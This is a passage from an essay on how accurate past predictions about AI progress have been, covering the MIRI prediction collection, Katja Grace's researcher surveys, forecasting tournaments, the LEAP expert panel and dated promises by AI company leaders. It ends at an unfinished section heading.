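The groups differ a lot after all. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", but the evidence is weak for ordinary AI researchers. If the 77 per cent of them who predicted dates within 75 years had spread those dates evenly, about 15 per cent would have fallen in any 15-year period, compared with the 27 per cent who actually chose 10 to 25 years. The samples are also tiny, as the medians in the last column come from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

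AGI researchers' median predicted date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. They may know something the others don't, but people who think human-level AI is close also have more reason to work on it. Around 2015, AI Impacts judged that this self-selection makes experts' dates too early, probably by decades. That judgement rested on the assumption that the optimists were wrong.

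### Whether the wait stays the same

The joke can only be true if people in different decades predicted roughly the same wait. Before checking this, AI Impacts removed duplicates from the collection, along with surveys recorded as single predictions, predictions that weren't really about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65.

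They also recorded two years for each statement instead of one middle year: the first year in which the person seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not, and the last year in which the person seemed to consider it less likely than not. The medians were 2037 and 2033. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 on both versions of the data. Neither method is clearly better. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Under the AI Impacts rules, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

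The median prediction put arrival 30 years away, and this wait barely changed over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar spreads, with differences small enough to be due to chance. But most of the 65 predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so they are a weak test of whether the wait changed.

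Six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than 30 years. If each had been as likely to fall above the median as below it, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The people who made early predictions were therefore probably more optimistic than those who made later ones, though their colleagues may not have been. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cites the 1972 survey of computer scientists, which had about ten times as many people and a median of fifty years (though it offered no option between twenty and fifty).

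Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a stronger conclusion from 15 predictions that had already failed. These had much the same spread of waits as the whole collection, so they inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are not a fair sample, because short ones fail first. Suppose that ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years, and that another thirty people do exactly the same every decade. In 2012, with no human-level AI, their predictions would stand like this:

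| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | 10 open | 10 open |
| 2010 | 10 open | 10 open | 10 open |

Half of the 60 failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all 120 predictions, even though nobody's prediction habits changed. For the two spreads to match, the people of 2010 would have had to predict differently from their predecessors. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore slight evidence *against* their inference. The direct comparison of predictions made before and after 2000 is better evidence for it, though still weak.

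People could keep predicting the same wait without making dates up. Someone might give human-level AI a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of twenty years passing without it is then 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so this person's median forecast is twenty years away now and will still be twenty years away next year. That is reasonable for a while. But the same person should have expected only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without human-level AI, and should have started doubting the 3.4 per cent well before then.

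The predicted wait has shortened since 2020. Sarma and colleagues still mention the pattern of 15-to-25-year waits, with a warning about the limited data, but they also report that the median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The wait therefore fell from about fifty years to about seven in six years. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the Metaculus date moved two years later over the year before February 2026.

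A crowd's median forecast can also change because different people are answering. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) avoids this by following individuals who had each made at least two forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, most of those who revised in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The chart relies on guesswork for some of the ranges and allows fairly loose definitions of AGI. Still, people who were simply adding twenty to the current year would not revise their dates this way. They seem to be reacting to new AI systems, perhaps too strongly.

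### The Maes-Garreau law

Another old suspicion is that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Maes had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Maes didn't keep the data, but according to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched for every one of them.

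Kevin Kelly of *Wired* turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity to test it and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. Half is not a majority, and the assumption is generous because few people live to 100.

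The MIRI collection gives the law little support. Sotala assumed a life of 80 years and found that 31 predictions put human-level AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 didn't. Armstrong and Sotala also looked for dates close to the predictor's death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years before or after it.

If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, as the Maes-Garreau law claims, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of about ten. Age and predicted wait would then have a strong negative correlation, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for copying minds into computers, which is what Maes studied, because that would save the predictor's life fairly directly, while human-level AI might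 not. The weak correlation is some evidence against wishful thinking as a major influence on predicted AI dates, though people can wish for things other than survival, such as funding.

### Whose predictions got collected

The 65 predictions in the cleaned-up collection span half a century, but Muehlhauser found that 46 of them, or about 70 per cent, came from three small groups. Five were forecasts that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s to discuss subjects such as the Singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

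Kruel's interviewees were varied, including a leading mathematician, a historian and Shane Legg. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the institute that paid for the collection, and Yudkowsky was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Wang and Potter may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thought that people who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in this collection.

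People who volunteer a date also tend to give earlier ones than people who are asked. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates up to two decades later, and roughly a decade later on average. The comparison was crude, and about half of the surveys showed no real difference. Still, it makes sense that volunteered dates would be earlier. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people are more likely to state beliefs that they think others don't share, and a prediction that AI is coming soon makes a better article than a prediction that it is a long way off.

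### Lists of failures

Some collections leave out successful predictions on purpose. In 2026 The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* drew attention to an online archive by Patrick Grady, the same one that marks Vinge's forecast as incorrect for 2023. Grady writes that its purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". The archive lists predictions that are still open and about twenty that failed, including the promise in *Life* that Minsky said was made up. It excludes predictions that came true, such as Kurzweil's on chess.

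A list of failed predictions is good evidence that eminent people have been confidently wrong about AI. It can't show how often they were wrong, because that depends on the total number of predictions that came due. The same 20 failures would be an 80% error rate if 25 predictions had come due, but only 5% if 400 had.

The list can also hide the direction of people's mistakes. Suppose 100 forecasts about AI come due in the same year. In 60 of them, forecasters predicted that AI would have done something by then, and 24 of those were right. In the other 40, they predicted that AI wouldn't have done something, and 30 of those were right. Of the 46 wrong forecasts, an archive of broken promises would include only the 36 in which people expected too much of AI. It would omit the ten in which they expected too little, as well as the 24 promises that came true.

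The annual State of AI Report has graded 59 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 53 per cent as hits, which leaves about 28 that were not. A list of only those 28 would be longer than Grady's list of failures, even though the report was right slightly more often than wrong. The 53 per cent may be generous, because the forecasts look only a year ahead and the report grades itself, as Kurzweil did, but it accounts for both hits and misses, which a list of failures does not.

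The blogger jessicata also grades both hits and misses in *2025 in AI predictions*. Of 11 predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were more or less false. The correct one came from a sceptic. Eight of the nine false predictions overestimated AI, while the ninth, jessicata's own, underestimated it by guessing that AI would still fail at a simple puzzle about repeated words. This is still a convenience sample, as jessicata acknowledges, and people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect a lot to happen.

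Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have a further problem that careful collecting cannot fix, because they all concern one event. Until it happens, predictions can only be proved wrong. If 100 people in 1990 had each named a different year from 1991 to 2090, there would be 36 failures and no successes by the end of 2026, even if human-level AI then arrived in 2040, in the middle of their guesses.

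## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive. Most of them would probably never have published a date themselves. About 28 of them (42 per cent) said it would take more than fifty years. Theirs is the only answer that hasn't proved wrong, because even the fifty-year deadline passed in 2022. They did better than Simon or Good, but being right was easy because, much like Brooks with his "no earlier than" forecasts, they didn't have to name the year they expected.

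Surveys can also ask about smaller events expected within a few years. Many of these have already happened, so people can check whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

### Thirty-two milestones

Katja Grace, who found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, ran the best-known survey of this kind in 2016. She emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) answered. She asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each one, she asked for the years by which AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of reaching it, and its chance of doing so by fixed dates such as 2026.

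In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the answers and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He compared the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50 per cent chance of reaching each milestone with the year AI first reached it. Two forecasts were exactly right: poker at the level of a World Series winner (2019) and a history essay for a high school class (2023). By his count, six other milestones arrived earlier than forecast and six later. Only one, beating the best humans at the phone game *Angry Birds*, was not reached by the year for which researchers had put the chance at 90 per cent.

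The number of milestones AI reached early depends on how two of them are scored. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as already done, but his table for a later round lists both as not yet done. Without them, four milestones came early instead of six. AI was ahead of the forecasts on writing code and answering open-ended questions, and behind them on *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds* and laundry.

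Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. About 740 researchers took part, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he wrote. All nine came before the year by which the new panel had given them a 50 per cent chance, and eight came before the year for a 10 per cent chance. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this in 2027.

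Perhaps researchers assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tested this explanation on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected them to take four to ten years. It also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

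Alexander's explanation is that many people don't work out a date. They choose a wait that sounds about right for a hard but possible problem, and the same wait sounds right whenever someone asks. If so, the median forecast should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas it shouldn't have moved if researchers had been tracking a real date and had learned nothing new. The actual shift was three years. On this account, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because "about seven years" happened to be a good answer for essays in 2016 but would be a terrible one in 2022.

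The largest errors since then have been in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected this in 2037. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which makes the 2016 forecast about forty years too late and the 2022 forecast about eleven. The 2016 panel also expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, but a system that can solve open research problems can almost certainly do that already.

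By contrast, the 2016 panel expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, and probably none can yet, given how slowly Brooks found robot hands to be improving. Making every date on the list earlier, or every date later, would have made some of the forecasts worse.

### How wording changes the date

Grace also asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other came at the end of a list of particular jobs, and asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be the same as the first or earlier. It was much later every time:

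| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A newspaper could truthfully have reported in 2016 that AI experts expected machines to overtake people in 45 years or in 122, depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs. People seem to become more cautious after thinking about real jobs, perhaps because they picture a surgeon or a plumber instead of "tasks". Neither number is clearly the researchers' real opinion. Alexander suspects that many of them had never thought about the matter in these terms, since most worked on particular problems such as computer vision.

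The effect also occurs with nearer events. In 2016, Grace asked for the year in which AI would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching a certain image-classification milestone, and the answer was 2020. When she asked for the chance that AI would reach it by 2026, the answer was also 50 per cent.

A headline year such as 2047 also depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a smooth curve through each person's points and combine the curves into one, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

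### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The third round, in October 2023, used nearly the same questions as the second, fourteen months earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. On the "every task" wording, the date for even odds shifted 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by one year between 2016 and 2022. On the "every occupation" wording, it shifted 48 years earlier.

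AI Impacts drew the 2023 sample from six venues, up from two, so the mix of specialists had also changed. That seems unlikely to explain such large shifts in both answers. More likely, researchers were reacting to ChatGPT, as the public was. They had reason to, but the progress behind it had been visible in their own field for several years, and the 2022 panel had still barely moved its date.

The 2023 panel also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, if science continued without disruption. That forecast can be scored in about a year. If machines have not reached that level, it will receive a very small Brier penalty, as Legg's 10 per cent forecast for 2018 did.

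### What researchers said about extinction

For one question in the 2023 survey, researchers estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or cause a similarly lasting and severe "disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 answers. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can choose between them to alarm or reassure readers.

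The question has no deadline, so no number of years without a catastrophe could show that the 5 per cent estimate was wrong. "Disempowerment" could also include a world in which everyone is alive but machines make the decisions. The answers are better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how likely the event is. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the worry extends well beyond a few campaigners.

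The results also depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University put almost the same question to their audience beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are more worried than most. A weaker selection effect could bias the researchers' surveys, because around four in five of the people Grace contacted in 2016 and 2022 didn't reply.

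Grace has run the survey four times, most recently in December 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd reports that the median researcher in that round, which had more than 1,000 respondents, didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI system produced what seems to be a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but if the solution is correct, it came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

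In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This is a policy preference, so nobody can score it as a forecast, and someone could hold it while thinking that catastrophe is quite unlikely.

### The persuasion tournament

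If AI researchers are poor at forecasting AI, people who are good at forecasting in general might do better. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, mostly on world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters kept up their performance for several years, so their records aren't just luck.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

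Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

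| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

For the Olympiad, the outcome *o* is 1, so the Brier penalties are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both scores are close to the worst possible. The two groups differed more than their Brier scores suggest, because the experts thought the medal almost four times as likely. The average Brier score across all four rows is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts.

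An event with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 tries, so one surprise proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, although they aren't independent, because a person who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four.

The participants expected too much progress on climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

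Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

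That result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict very well. A forecaster who assumed no change in AI test scores after 2022 would have done terribly. Still, forecasters should have a specific reason to predict a break from a steady trend, and "this seems too fast" has been a poor reason for AI since 2022.

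Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also done less well on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. If something has happened *s* times in *n* chances, the rule puts the probability of it happening at the next chance at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points across all the questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the forecasters were worse at the subject.

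### One year ahead

For 2025 there is a much closer test. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people around the start of the year to forecast where AI would be at the end of it, and 421 did. The research group Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. These are the main questions, with the median forecast for each:

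| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
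| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |

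The forecasters predicted the test scores well. They were almost exactly right on research problems and mathematics, somewhat too high on software repair, and about 20 points too low on hacking. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, the ranges contained it between 70 and 87 per cent of the time, which is good calibration. Some of the scores are slightly uncertain because OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

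The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, and their 80 per cent ranges contained the actual result only 58 per cent of the time. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from Epoch AI's figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

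The biological risk question depended on whether a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make a biological weapon. Many participants argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the risk level could also rise if models helped novices with known threats, and it rose for that reason. OpenAI sets these levels itself, so the participants were partly forecasting a company's decision. The three median forecasts about risk levels have an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50 per cent to each.

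By contrast, the participants overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading national worry by the end of 2025, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem barely changed. The online panic about extinction that Axios described came nine months after that date.

The AI Digest recruited these forecasters mostly through X and its own newsletter, and they were not typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Surprisingly, they still underestimated how much money AI companies would make. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the tests as those who expected them later, so the year's results didn't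 favour either group.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, repeated the exercise for this year. Its questions resolve at the end of December.

### The expert panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month or so. The experts in the second round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so the forecasts were probably considered with some care.

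The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities were still too low. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved just two that earlier models hadn't. That is a fair complaint about how much AI improved in that month, but the forecast of 14 per cent was too low regardless.

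Something similar happened with tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the panel's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

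Todd, a panel member, gives two more cases. He forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

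Todd says the forecasts were low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thinks he misread the early scores. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a good one.

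But Todd notes that most forecasters on the panel correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems is harder to score. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The more hopeful panellists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within about a year and a half. At least one more sceptical panellist cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The apparent Navier–Stokes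 solution came from OpenAI, about twenty months after the Google DeepMind head's remark.

Even if that solution holds up, the 10 per cent forecast isn't necessarily wrong. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many doubters gave this as a reason for low numbers in 2027 and 2030, so their forecasts were partly about how quickly a committee would act. Other panellists thought that AI couldn't do creative mathematics, and the hundreds of open problems it has solved since then suggest that they were wrong.

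Wording has caused problems here too. The panel's first report said experts gave a "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 23 per cent chance. As readers pointed out in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the survey question was what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" whatever happened, the survey would still give 23 per cent, even if none of them thought rapid progress was possible. The institute corrected the report.

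In the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that general AI existed. The definition requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panellists do agree before 2100, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40 per cent (80 per cent times 50 per cent). By 2065 it is 60 per cent, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. The superforecasters' year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although they had been the more doubtful group in the 2022 tournament.

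### From one-year forecasts to catastrophe

Good one-year forecasts of test scores show that someone understands how fast AI is improving. Catastrophe depends on much more, including who uses the systems, whether the systems escape control and how people respond. The AI Digest results are a reason not to treat forecasting all of this as one skill, because the same people who were close on mathematics were far off on revenue and public concern, too high on one and too low on the other.

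A quiet year is also very weak evidence about a small long-range risk. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance between now and 2100, and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If the first person spreads the risk evenly over 74 years, the chance in any one year is

1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14 per cent.

If nothing happens in 2027, that person's Brier penalty for the year is about 0.000002. The other person's is even smaller, but the difference is too small to be a sensible basis for choosing between them. A forecast that gives catastrophe a 50 per cent chance by 2030 is much easier to test, since each year without one should count noticeably against it.

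The persuasion tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about extinction and other long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the rest. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress and had a worse record on AI than the experts, but this doesn't show which group was right about the risk of extinction.

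More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 9 per cent.

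## Dated scenarios and company leaders' promises since 2016

Forecasters on panels and in tournaments mostly expected too little from AI after 2022, while critics often accuse the people who build and sell it of expecting too much. Axios complained in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) that the industry kept promising vast breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". Anyone can check the promises that came with a date.

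### Claims with a deadline

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than these doctors, who read X-rays and other scans, though he added that it might take ten years. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Hinton was partly right about capability, because within five years programs could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting breast cancer on a scan. But radiologists do much more than that, and a country that had stopped training them in 2016 would now have too few.

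Elon Musk said in October 2016 that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch". In April 2019 he promised over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Neither happened. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Waymo had already opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, though it had only a few hundred cars.

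Musk's claims about AI in general have a similar history. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata marks this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. In 2025 Musk made a stronger claim, that a superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". That prediction runs to the end of 2026 and looks almost certain to fail, because people still do many things better than any AI.

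Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't say whose code, or how to count it. A share of all the lines in the world would mean little, because a script can generate thousands of useless ones. He was talking about jobs, and one of jessicata's readers suggested that he meant economically useful code. jessicata marks the claim as false "in the relevant sense", and another reader linked to a check that found it false even at Anthropic.

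After the deadline, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When an interviewer pressed him, he said he meant "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere". The critical essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* likens this to Kurzweil's defences of his own predictions. The comparison seems fair, because listeners in March would not have taken "the code" to mean only the code on many teams.

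Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed too, which seems harsh, since by September 2025 customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of over $500 million a year. The claim is probably too vague to judge either way, because Altman said "may" and didn't say how large the change would be.

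AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and counts one as a success, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. It collects "the loudest public predictions", so this 20 per cent success rate does not represent AI forecasts in general.

In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), the company describes the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

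That is roughly what an intern would be expected to do, so it is reasonable to count this as a success. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, and the definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. An intern who finishes one such task in ten is much less useful than one who finishes nine. The 2028 goal has the same problem unless OpenAI says beforehand what a "legitimate" researcher must be able to do.

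Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". One of jessicata's readers pointed out that this claim is narrower than it sounds, because the company also describes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, whereas discoveries that win Nobel prizes usually take years.

Company leaders have a financial reason to sound optimistic. Like the AGI researchers who predict early dates, they may also be self-selected, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to grade Kurzweil's predictions, suggested to Fortune (2025). If so, the leaders may be sincere, but their agreement with one another is still weak evidence.

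Some bold predictions came true, or nearly did. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so Schmidt was at most a few months early.

### Scenarios written in 2021 and 2024

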